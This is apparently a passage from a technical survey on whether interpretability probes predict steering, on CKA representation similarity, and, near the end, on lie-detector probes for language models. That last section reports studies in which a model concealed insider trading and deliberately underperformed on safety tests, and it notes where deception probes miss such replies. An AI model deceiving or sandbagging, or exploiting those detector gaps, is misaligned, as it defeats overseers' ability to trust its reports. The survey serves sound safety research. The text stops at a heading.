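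In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a 2-billion-parameter chat model, 50 questions about real things and 50 about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the invented things from the real ones with an AUROC of 1.000.

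They then used the cosine to compare directions that detect an invented thing with a direction that produces a refusal. The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

Galeone and colleagues built the refusal direction from the table that turns the final activation into logits. The table has one row of weights per token, and adding a token's row to the activation raises that token's logit. They averaged the rows for tokens that open a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracted the average for tokens that open a compliant answer, such as "Yes" and "The". They built one of the two detection directions the same way, subtracting the average for confident openers such as "Paris" from the average for cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". The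 other detection direction was the difference between the mean activations for invented and real things.

| Detection direction | AUROC | Cosine with refusal direction | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the output table | about 1 | 0.12 | Made-up answers fell from about 70% to about 40% |
| Difference in means | 1.000 | −0.06 | Refusals became rarer and made-up answers more common |

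Steering with the difference in means had the opposite of the intended effect, even though that direction separates the two groups perfectly. Steering with the other direction helped somewhat, so "failed control" describes only the first detector well.

Galeone and colleagues also rotated the partly successful direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and tested it on harder questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously made-up names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. But it isn't clear that the rotation helped. In a preliminary test with 20 invented things, the model refused 60% of the questions without steering, 85% with the unrotated direction and 80 to 90% at all other angles up to 90 degrees.

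The cosine of 0.12 may partly reflect the choice of tokens. "I" is promoted and "The" is subtracted in both lists, while "It" is promoted in one and subtracted in the other. If all the token rows were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. That could explain why the cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families and was the same in Gemma before and after chat training.

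In a contrasting case, one vector could be used both to detect a behavior and to control it. When asked for JSON, a data format, the same model always wrapped its reply in code-block markers. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output table's row for the code-block marker from its row for an opening brace. The resulting vector separated wrapped from clean replies. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from every reply and left the JSON valid, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

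Galeone and colleagues tested whether the cosine between a detector and a steering direction predicts whether a behavior can be steered, and concluded that it does not. In the JSON case, the cosine is 1 only because they used the same vector for both. A difference in means between wrapped and clean replies is nearly perpendicular to the vector that removes the markers, just as the detector and steering direction are in the case of invented things. The two cases differ in how well the steering direction also classifies. The JSON vector has an AUROC of about 1, while the refusal direction separates invented from real things with an AUROC of only about 0.7. A researcher can check this only after finding a direction that steers, so the check can't replace the steering experiment.

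Models with similar cosines also behaved differently. Llama-3.2-1B, with a cosine of 0.20, refused every question about an invented thing, while Gemma answered most of them.

### Readable from the first checkpoint

The mismatch might disappear as a model trains or grows. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for this in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. The study covered six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000, and four kinds of task. Xun fixed the measurements and decision rules before collecting the data.

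The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 for every model size from the first checkpoint. The models' own answers took much longer to become informative. In the 12B model, the AUROC of the logit margin rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over training.

To test steering, Xun added the probe's direction to the activations at one layer, measured the change in the logit margin, and compared it with the effect of equally large pushes in random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, the change was within two standard deviations of the random average. Four of the other five changes were negative, meaning that pushing towards the answer made it less likely, and all four occurred in the first 2,000 steps. The fifth was positive, in the 12B model at step 8,000, but it had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of 48 such tests should fall outside the band by chance, so five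 exceptions are not strong evidence of a steering effect.

This tested one very simple edit. Xun chose it as the most direct check on whether a direction that works well for reading also works for steering, and notes that the result doesn't count against trained interventions or changes to a model's weights. Stronger pushes within the planned range made no difference. But the measurement was too coarse to detect small effects in the largest models. The noise level was about 0.03 logits in the 6.9B and 12B models, and the biggest effect anywhere was 0.016.

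The near-perfect probe results are also questionable. After 1,000 steps the larger models' margins were barely better than guessing, so they had probably not computed the answers. The probes may have been detecting a difference in the prompts' wording, which would be present in the activations from the start. If so, there was no reason for the later layers to use that direction as an answer.

Xun's two main hypotheses were that the onset of control shifts with model size and that control develops in a consistent direction over training. Both results were indeterminate under the rules set in advance. The confidence interval for the effect of size was −0.60 to 0.87, and only three of the six sizes showed a clear trend over training. A repeat with two OLMo-2 models gave results in the same direction as the main descriptive results, but the rules allowed no verdict stronger than "weak" for so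 few sizes.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Neither study tells us how much a given push should change the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive this for small pushes. They first choose a set of tokens that express the concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let r be 1 for these tokens and 0 for all others, and let P be their total probability. The derivation has four steps:

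1. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the logits by approximately Δz = Jv. The table J contains the slopes, meaning how fast each logit changes with each entry of the activation.
2. The softmax turns these into changes in probability. Token i changes by approximately pᵢ(Δzᵢ − m), where m is the average of all the logit changes, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. A token therefore gains only if its logit rises by more than this average.
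3. Summing over the concept's tokens gives ΔP ≈ Σ rᵢpᵢΔzᵢ − P·m. This is the covariance of r and Δz, with each token weighted by its current probability.
4. Any covariance equals the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

ΔP ≈ SD(Δz) × SD(r) × Corr(r, Δz)

The first factor is capacity, or how much the push spreads the logits apart. A push that raised every logit equally would have no effect. The second is responsiveness, √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens. It is greatest when P is one half. The third is alignment, or whether the logits that rise belong to the concept's tokens.

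Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, "cannot" with a probability of 0.2, and "sure" and "the" with 0.4 each. A push changes their logits by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. The probability-weighted average change is 0.06, so the probability of "cannot" rises by about 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.06) = 0.048. The exact softmax gives 0.051. The first row of this table breaks the same push into its factors, and the other rows change one thing at a time.

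| Case | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original push | 0.150 | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.048 |
| Logit changes a tenth as large | 0.015 | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.0048 |
| "cannot" starts at 0.002, the others at 0.499 | 0.101 | 0.045 | 0.13 | +0.0006 |
| Logit changes of 0, +0.15 and −0.15 | 0.134 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Original push with the signs reversed | 0.150 | 0.40 | −0.80 | −0.048 |

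In the third row, the logit changes are the same as in the first, but all three factors fall because each gives more weight to tokens that are already likely. In the fourth row, the push moves a lot of probability, but only between "sure" and "the".

Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using differences in means as the steering directions and 16,000 passages of web text. Steering raised the concept's probability 84% less in the bottom quarter of capacity than in the top quarter, and 95% less in the bottom quarter of responsiveness than in the top. When alignment was low, steering toward a concept could suppress it. Some drop of this kind follows from the algebra, so the findings about how the factors are distributed in real models are more informative.

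Capacity was scarce, as the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 of roughly 4,000 directions, depending on the model. Compared with random directions, probe directions had 38% more capacity and difference-in-means directions had 90% more. A probe can therefore be very accurate even though the later layers hardly respond to most of its direction.

Alignment depended heavily on the prompt. Shafran and Geva computed the direction that would best promote a given concept in each context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction computed for another context had at most 40% of the alignment of the one computed for the context being tested, and less than 10% in early layers.

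One of their examples is the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They pushed the activations towards green at different positions and calculated the effect on the probability of "green" as the next token. The last position had the highest capacity but an alignment of only 0.14. At the earlier word "green" the alignment was 0.88, and a push there had 3.2 times the effect. So the effect of the same direction in the same layer depended heavily on which word received the push. A single cosine computed from the model's weights, like the one Galeone and colleagues tested, can't capture this.

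The analysis also suggests a way to make probes that steer better. Shafran and Geva trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the steering score, which combines the concept's presence with the text's fluency, rose by a median of 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. In many cases the restricted probes only matched a plain difference in means, so most of the gain comes from fixing a weakness of probes as steering directions.

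### Signals of correctness that don't correct

Each concept in that study has a fixed set of tokens, but correctness has no such set because the right next token depends on the question. A direction that makes the right token more likely for one question may well make a wrong one more likely for the next.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) searched for a correctness direction in a model small enough to examine closely. They trained the 3-million-parameter model from scratch on a puzzle that involves combining numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, a correct solution is 10 × 50 − 75. The model writes out each step and can go back when it reaches a dead end.

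Early in the written steps, a probe could already predict better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and its AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The high final value is not too surprising, since by then the text itself often shows whether the search has succeeded.

Nwadike and colleagues then steered with probe directions, differences in means, and vectors optimized directly to make correct answers more likely. They varied the layer, component, position, strength and number of times they applied the steering, but nothing helped reliably. In tests on attention heads with 256 puzzles each, the best difference in means corrected five wrong answers and spoiled four right ones, and the best optimized vector corrected five and spoiled three. Probe directions in all 22 available heads corrected three and spoiled seven. Steering more times changed more answers, mostly for the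 worse.

The failure of the optimized vectors is the most informative result, because they don't depend on a probe having found the right direction. It suggests that no single fixed direction improves this model's reasoning, as we would expect if the helpful direction changes from puzzle to puzzle. Results from a model of this size can't show whether the same is true of larger models.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, on medical exam questions. The study focuses on wrong answers to questions the model gets right in at least 60% of repeated tries. Liu calls these errors "overthinking", a label that describes only the pattern of answers, not a known cause. A probe distinguished them from the model's other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Its average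 accuracy over the two kinds was 62.3%. The signal is real but weak, whereas detection in the Norlandia experiment was perfect.

Liu tried 29 configurations of steering with fixed directions on 1,273 questions, and none gave a reliable improvement. The pushes were strong enough to matter, since between 38% and 56% of the answers changed in the conditions that Liu examined in full. The same code worked with a refusal direction, which makes a programming error unlikely.

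One likely reason is that about 88% of the direction for overthinking errors was shared with a general direction from wrong answers to right ones. Pushing every response along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction lowered it by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The direction therefore seems to carry something necessary for answering at all, as well as the trace of this kind of error.

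Timing may matter too. The probe read the last token of a finished response. A probe that read the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached only 54.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The signal mostly develops as the model writes, so it may be a result of the faulty reasoning rather than its cause.

A small network trained to edit the activations did somewhat better than any fixed direction. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. The activations were also useful without steering. When Liu used a correctness probe to withhold the 40% of answers it rated least trustworthy, accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points.

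### Steering where the logit lens reads nothing

If an accurate probe is a poor guide to steering, the model's unembedding matrix, which converts its final activations into token scores, may be a better one. The logit lens applies this matrix to the activations of an earlier layer, as though the model had stopped there, to show which tokens score highest. It involves no training, so it can't learn a direction that separates the examples but that the model doesn't use.

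Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, compared the lens with steering on 24 sets of questions with two possible answers. The lens's best accuracy in any layer predicted how much steering with a difference in means could raise the probability of a chosen answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Part of this correlation comes from sets on which both the lens and steering failed. Without those sets, the correlation was about 0.5 in two smaller models and at least 0.84 in the other three.

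Trained probes did not help in choosing which layer to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, a probe was more than 93% accurate in every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect. Steering towards Paris in layer 22, where some of the answers could be decoded with the lens, made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering towards Paris had no effect in layer 13, where none of the answers could be decoded.

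One exception was a set of questions about gender. The lens was right half the time, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa suggests that steering had little room to raise it because it was already about 0.4. But by Shafran and Geva's formula, 0.4 is close to the probability at which steering has the most effect, so low capacity or poor alignment seems a more likely explanation.

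In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) reports that steering worked well in cases where the lens read nothing, which appears to contradict this idea. The study used function vectors. To make one, Nadaf took the average activation after prompts with worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and subtracted the average after prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples should make the model do the task.

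Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 72 cases in all. Steering counted as successful if accuracy was above 10%, and the lens if the right token was among its top ten in more than 10% of examples. Both succeeded in 58 cases and both failed in one. In ten cases only steering succeeded, and in three only the lens did. These three contradict Nadaf's statement that steering did at least as well as the lens on every task. The most striking gap was for capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering reached 88% accuracy and the lens never got above 5.6%.

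"Decodable" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this discussion. It means that the answer can be read from an intermediate layer using the model's own output table, without a trained probe. This method, the lens, may miss information stored in a form that later layers will convert. Nadaf checked for this by training a small nonlinear probe, which recovered the answer in five of the ten cases.

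The other five cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Three of them come from the task of naming an object's color. There are so few common colors that a control probe, trained on shuffled answers, ranked the right one in its top ten 88% to 99% of the time. A probe trained on the real answers could hardly do better, so the test couldn't have detected the information. That leaves two cases out of 72 in which a reasonable search failed to find the answer.

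The two scores also measure different things. In the main comparison, the lens score came from runs without steering and counted only the first token of the answer. The steering score counted the answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, usually five. For capitals in Llama, the lens rarely found the answer even in the steered runs, where its best score was 7.8%. In the last layer the lens shows the model's actual output, so the steered model must have started most replies with some other token and named the capital a little later.

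A vector can steer a model without pointing towards any answer. When Nadaf passed function vectors through the output table, the top tokens were mostly fragments unrelated to the task, even for vectors that gave over 90% accuracy. The vectors worked best in early layers, often more than 20 layers before the answers became readable with the lens. In Nadaf's interpretation, a function vector works like an instruction, such as "give the capital", that the later layers carry out.

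This fits with Billa's results. Billa's vectors push towards one particular answer, so they work in layers where answers can already be decoded with the output table. A function vector has to be added before the layers that look up the answer. Shafran and Geva's capacity and alignment depend on everything that happens between the push and the output, so a direction can score well on both even if applying the output table to it directly gives nothing meaningful.

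### What a successful steer proves

Successful steering shows that a researcher can change a behavior by intervening on a direction, but it doesn't show that the direction is a variable the model normally uses. Joshi and colleagues draw a distinction between associations and interventions that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has a third rung for counterfactuals. Counterfactuals concern single cases, such as what change would have made a model refuse a specific prompt that got past its safeguards. Evidence from one rung does not establish claims on the rung above. In their refusal example, successful steering doesn't show that researchers have found the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect would carry over to new ways of tricking the model.

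A direction that steers a model is also rarely the only one that produces the same behavior. Nadaf cites work by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all made a model write code. The model presumably doesn't have 800 separate variables for deciding whether to write code. If researchers had found only one of these vectors, they could easily have concluded from its success that it was the variable the model uses.

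One way to test whether a model normally uses a direction is to check whether its behavior varies with that direction when no one is steering. *Representation Without Control* does this with Gemma 3 4B. The prompts described gains and losses that were either final or still only on paper, and the model chose how much to bet or invest next. A direction in layer 18 separated the two kinds of prompt, including new ones. Before adjusting for other features of the prompts, an increase of one standard deviation along the direction went with bets that were 84 Swiss francs higher. After adjusting for features such as the topic and the size of the sums, the difference shrank to 5 francs, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

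Steering failed in the same study. The median change in the bets was zero at every steering strength, and the average rose slightly whether the push was positive or negative. Even if steering had worked, the first result would still be a reason to doubt that the model relies on this direction to choose a bet.

Even a more demanding intervention can mislead. To find a variable, some researchers use a form of activation patching that copies only the value along one direction, then check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a direction can pass this test even when the model doesn't use the variable.

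They start with a thought experiment. Take a model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, and add a neuron that registers whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no connection to anything later. The new model behaves exactly like the old one. Suppose the neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and another entry, which does control the verb, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The activations for two singular subjects are then:

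- "The man next to the counter": (−2, −1)
- "The woman next to the counter": (2, −1)

The model continues both with "is". An activation's value along the diagonal direction depends on the sum of its two entries, which is −3 for the man and 1 for the woman. To give the man's activation the woman's value along this direction, we add 2 to each entry, which produces (0, 1). The second entry is now positive, so the model writes "are".

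Copying a value from a sentence about a woman made the verb plural. The gender neuron supplied the difference between the sentences, the number entry changed the verb, and only the direction the researcher chose linked the two. Someone who saw only the result might wrongly conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are". Sutter and colleagues call such a direction a parasite feature. They report that Distributed Alignment Search, a widely used search method, finds parasite features in real models, in one task about grammatical agreement and another about adding two-digit numbers.

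Ordinary steering vectors can have the same flaw without any search. If the feminine subjects in a set of example sentences were also plural more often, the difference in means between feminine and masculine subjects would contain some of the number direction. The vector would classify gender and steer verbs, but the steering would come from its number component rather than the gender component that classifies.

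In the thought experiment, deleting the extra neuron would expose the mistake, because the model's behavior would stay the same. Real models don't have such a neatly separated neuron. Sutter and colleagues point out that even defining when two directions in a network operate independently is difficult, so we can't tell from steering alone whether a steering vector works through the variable it is named after.

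## When two models look alike inside and act differently

To compare two models, such as a chatbot before and after an update, researchers often score how similarly the two arrange the same inputs internally. One popular score is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) to find matching layers in networks trained from different random starting points. It works well for that, but two models with a CKA near 1 can still refuse different requests.

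### How CKA works

The researcher runs both models on the same inputs and stores the activations from one layer of each in two tables, X and Y. Each table has a row for every input and a column for every entry of the activation. After subtracting each column's average, the researcher computes

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of a column of Y and a column of X, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The bars mean the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA can also be computed by making a table for each model of the dot products between every pair of inputs' representations, then taking the cosine between the two tables. CKA runs from 0 to 1.

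Rotating all of a model's activations together doesn't change the score, because their dot products stay the same. Changing their overall scale doesn't either, because the division cancels it. The output layer also doesn't affect the score, so the two models in the first section that had identical activations but gave opposite answers would have a CKA of 1. Applying CKA to the outputs wouldn't help. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that a score that doesn't depend on the order of the columns can't distinguish a model that is certain of one answer from one that is certain of another.

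### A small feature that decides refusals

Suppose a model's activations have two entries, a large one for a prompt's topic and a small one for whether the prompt is harmful.

| Prompt | Topic | Harm | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, harmful | 10 | 1 | refuses |
| Chemistry, harmless | 10 | −1 | answers |
| Banking, harmful | −10 | 1 | refuses |
| Banking, harmless | −10 | −1 | answers |

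Both columns already average zero. XᵀX contains 400 for topic, 4 for harm and zeros elsewhere, so ‖XᵀX‖ is √(400² + 4²), or about 400.02. A second model keeps only the topic column. Its YᵀY is 400 and its YᵀX is (400, 0), which gives

CKA = 400² / (400.02 × 400) ≈ 0.99995

The second model has lost the distinction that decides refusals. Whatever its later layers do, it must either refuse both chemistry prompts or answer both, and the same holds for the two banking prompts. It will therefore differ from the original on two of the four prompts.

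A third model keeps only the harm column. YᵀY is 4 and YᵀX is (0, 4), so CKA is 4² / (400.02 × 4), or about 0.01. Yet this model can refuse exactly the same prompts as the original, so CKA ranks the two altered models in the wrong order for anyone interested in refusals.

This happens because a feature's weight in ‖XᵀX‖² grows with the fourth power of its size. Topic is ten times as large as harm, so it counts 10,000 times as much. Even if the harm values were 5 and −5, half the size of the topic values, removing them would still leave a CKA of 0.97. Kornblith and colleagues wanted large patterns to dominate because separately trained networks tend to share them. That helps when matching layers, but a small feature can still control an important behavior.

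One unusual input can also make CKA misleadingly low. Klabunde and colleagues describe work by Davari and colleagues, who took two identical sets of activations and moved a single input's activations in the second set. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate. We can reproduce this by giving the harm-only model 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and raising one harmful prompt's value from 1 to a million. CKA with the unaltered copy drops to about 0.001, but a cut-off at zero still classifies every prompt correctly.

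### How well the scores track behavior

If two models behave differently, their activations must differ in some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. Klabunde and colleagues stress that models with dissimilar activations can still produce the same outputs. They conclude that one generally can't expect similarity in activations to correlate with similarity in behavior.

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) proposed a way to check how strongly similarity scores track differences in behavior. The researcher collects networks that differ in some measurable ability, then computes the rank correlation between those differences and the differences measured by each score. One score, orthogonal Procrustes, rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. As Klabunde and colleagues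 summarize the tests, it generally followed changes in accuracy better than another score, CKA. When the experimenters deleted components of the activations, CKA still indicated high similarity after accuracy had dropped by more than 15 percent.

The toy example suggests a reason. Procrustes weights features by the square of their size, so harm makes up 1% of the total instead of 0.01%. But it still rates the wrong model as closer to the original, with the topic-only model at a distance of 2 and the harm-only model at 20.

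A later benchmark, ReSi, tested more than 20 measures on vision, text and graph models, and none was consistently best. On one of its tests, the measure with the best average rank placed anywhere from 1st to 18th, depending on the models and data. Similarity scores also depend on the inputs. Cui and colleagues found that two untrained random networks could have a higher CKA than two networks trained for the same task, because early layers largely reproduce the similarities already present in the inputs.

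Model stitching comes closer to testing function. The researcher joins the early layers of one model to the late layers of another through a small trained connector and checks whether the combination still works. In the toy example, stitching would get both cases right, because a connector can enlarge or move the harm feature but can't recreate it from topic alone. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared stitching with CKA on image classifiers and found that CKA could differ considerably from the functional similarity that stitching revealed. It also notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning.

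Good performance doesn't determine how a network arranges its inputs either. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used a task in which people pick the odd one out of three images. It treated the two images with the most similar activations as a pair and the third as the network's choice. Agreement with people was almost unrelated to how accurately the networks classified images (r = 0.099), and depended much more on the training objective than on the architecture. A learned linear transformation of the activations raised agreement substantially, so the activations already contained much of the relevant information, but not weighted in a way that matched people's choices. These choices are calculated from activations, though, so they aren't behavior in the sense of network outputs.

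Representations that match people's more closely don't guarantee better results. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) cites a U-shaped relationship in learning from few examples, where both highly aligned and highly misaligned models did better than those in between.

In models of molecules, composition, meaning which atoms a molecule contains, is a real counterpart to the topic feature. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, trained linear probes on ten such models to predict the energy gap between a molecule's highest filled and lowest empty electron levels. With the full activations, every model's probe explained at least 62% of the variation. But composition alone predicts much of the gap. After Steier removed everything that composition could linearly predict, the probes explained between 8%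 and 53%. Retraining one architecture to predict energy instead of the gap cut its figure from 44% to 8%. Steier did not compute CKA, but the result shows how a strong shared feature can hide large differences in the rest of the activations.

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, did find a link between representational similarity and behavior. They had 23 open-weight language models play eight games in 276 pairs, including each model with itself, and measured each pair's similarity by computing CKA on ordinary text rather than on the games. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner guessed the secret word. The predicted number of correct guesses was about 66% higher at the highest observed similarity than at the lowest. More similar pairs also cooperated more in three economic games. Their joint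 creative writing was less novel, though this effect varied in strength and was not always significant. The overall pattern remained after controls for model size and differences in performance.

The association was strongest in early layers, which led Potter and colleagues to suggest that similar models share an understanding of words. That would help with hints and guesses, but it doesn't mean the models have the same values or refuse the same requests. The study measured how well two models interact, and models that interact well may still act differently on their own.

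### Before and after fine-tuning

How far fine-tuning lowers the CKA between models that start from the same weights depends on the task and on which activations the researcher compares. In *SliceFine* (2025), final-layer CKA between the original and fine-tuned models stayed high on two tasks about recognizing paraphrases and duplicate questions. On tasks about sentiment and grammar, it fell further when the fine-tuning method could change the model more freely. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared versions of a translation model fine-tuned for different languages. Their average CKA was often above 0.95 on the source side, even in layer 36, but in some cases below 0.20 on the target side.

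The size of the change is also a poor guide to whether it is good or bad. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) compared further-trained versions of Llama-3-8B with the original. Versions that had changed more tended to have a lower loss in later training (rank correlation −0.38) but to predict unseen text worse (0.35). Both correlations are modest.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, asked whether the layers that change most during fine-tuning matter most to performance. They fine-tuned four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment, question answering and translation. They estimated how much each fine-tuned model's performance depended on each internal connection, using a method that approximates the effect of corrupting the input. The activations changed most in roughly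 the last tenth of the layers. The important connections also clustered in certain layers, but how much a layer changed was only weakly related to its importance. This can happen because a component that the original model already used for the task can remain essential without changing.

CKA can suggest where to look for the cause of a change in behavior. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice. The original model recommended urgent care in reply to 29.0% of 93 urgent prompts. Fine-tuning on the bad advice lowered this rate by 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval), while fine-tuning on correct advice had no significant effect.

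CKA between the two versions was lowest in the third-to-last layer. When Ciaperoni and colleagues copied the original's activations into that layer of the altered model, the urgent-care rate rose by 11.8 points. Copying in the other direction lowered the original's rate by 18.3 points, while copying in an early layer had no significant effect. The comparison between layers is biased toward the late one. The models differed little in the early layers by CKA, so there may have been little to copy, and late activations already carry much of the answer because they are so close to the output.

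In three larger models, raw CKA was less useful because it was lowest in the last layer, where copying the activations just reproduces the original's output. A few very large entries dominated the score, so the team standardized every entry to the same spread and recomputed the score.

| Model | Lowest raw CKA | Lowest standardized CKA | Layer used for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | third-to-last | not needed | third-to-last |
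| Qwen3-4B | last | 15 of 36 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | last | 13 of 32 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | last | last | third-to-last |

Copying moved the answers towards the original's in all four models, but the team used the layer with the lowest score only in the smallest model and Llama. In Qwen3-4B, copying at layer 15 produced some broken text, so they used the layer with the next-lowest score. In the toy example, standardizing would lower the topic-only model's CKA from 0.99995 to 0.71. It works there because harm has an entry to itself, whereas a real feature may be spread thinly over thousands of entries.

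*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) made a more targeted measurement by tracking the direction for harmfulness through fine-tuning. *HARC* (2026) reports that this direction differs from the direction for refusal in some layers. Harmful fine-tuning turned the harmfulness direction by 54.4 degrees on average, and the probability that a reply opened with a refusal fell from between 0.52 and 0.92, depending on the model, to between 0.03 and 0.07. With a defense applied during training, the direction turned by only 20.4 degrees and the probability stayed between 0.34 and 0.77. CKA could miss such a turn if the other directions turned with it. The internal and behavioral results agree, but they don't establish that the turn caused the loss of refusals.

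### When a score supports a prediction

A similarity score can support a prediction about behavior if researchers have already measured how the two are related in comparable models, using the same kind of inputs, layers and score. Potter and colleagues' results might therefore help in choosing a pair of models for a cooperative task. They give no basis for predicting that a model with a CKA of 0.99 to its predecessor will refuse the same requests. Without measurements relating CKA to refusals, a high CKA shows only that the largest features kept their arrangement on the inputs tested.

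Better prompts can make the CKA score more relevant. If we compare the toy models on only the two chemistry prompts, subtracting the average removes topic. The harm-only model then has a CKA of 1 with the original, and the topic-only model has no variation left to compare. For a real model, prompts that match in topic, length and style but differ in harmfulness would have a similar effect, though other large differences may remain.

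The disagreement rate, the share of prompts on which the two models act differently, should accompany the score. Comparing overall refusal rates isn't enough, because the topic-only model might refuse both chemistry prompts and answer both banking prompts. It would then have the same 50% refusal rate as the original but disagree with it on half the prompts.

Klabunde and colleagues note that the possible range of disagreement rates between two models depends on how often each model is wrong. If each prompt has two possible answers and each model gets 10% of prompts wrong, the models can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 20% of them. A chatbot's answers also vary from run to run, so the disagreement rate between two models should be compared with the rate between repeated runs of the same model. A model can become much more likely to comply without its answer changing, so the probability of a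 refusal is worth recording as well as the answer.

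## Deception: when a lie detector and the model's conduct disagree

Two chatbots might both write "I have no hidden goal" when this is true of only one. We can't tell which from the sentence alone, so researchers have built lie detectors that read the models' activations. Such a detector is only useful if it sometimes contradicts what the model says, and when it does, we need a way to tell whether the model lied or the detector was wrong.

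Researchers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a wrong answer given in ignorance isn't a lie. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The conversation may clearly establish the fact, for example through the output of a tool the model has just used. The model may state the fact reliably once the researcher removes the pressure to say otherwise. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact. This working definition of belief doesn't settle whether models have beliefs in the human sense.

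### Truth probes and deception probes

Researchers train a truth probe on statements labeled true or false, such as claims about which country a city is in. To use it as a lie detector, they run it on the model's replies and flag those it classifies as false. They train a deception probe on responses labeled honest or deceptive, so its labels describe whether the speaker is being honest rather than whether the sentence is true.

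The best-known deception probes come from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They tried two training sets, which von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. One set presented each true scientific fact twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. Because the fact is the same both times, the probe can only learn what the instruction changes in the activations. The other set contained simple role-play scenes in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

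Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in more realistic settings, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately did badly on safety tests. The probes distinguished honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. With the cut-off set to give 1% false positives on ordinary chat, their probe detected 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still considered this insufficient as a robust defense.

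The second result did not hold up when Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?*. They found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the cut-off, and correcting it lowered the share of deceptive responses caught at a 1% false positive rate to 73.2%. The correction leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a probe can rank responses almost perfectly and still miss about a quarter of the deceptive ones at that cut-off.

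The 1% also applies only to chat that has nothing to do with deception. An honest reply in a conversation about insider trading is a harder test, because it shares its topic and vocabulary with dishonest replies. A probe that partly responds to text about dishonesty could raise many more false alarms on such replies.

### Scores that collapse or reverse

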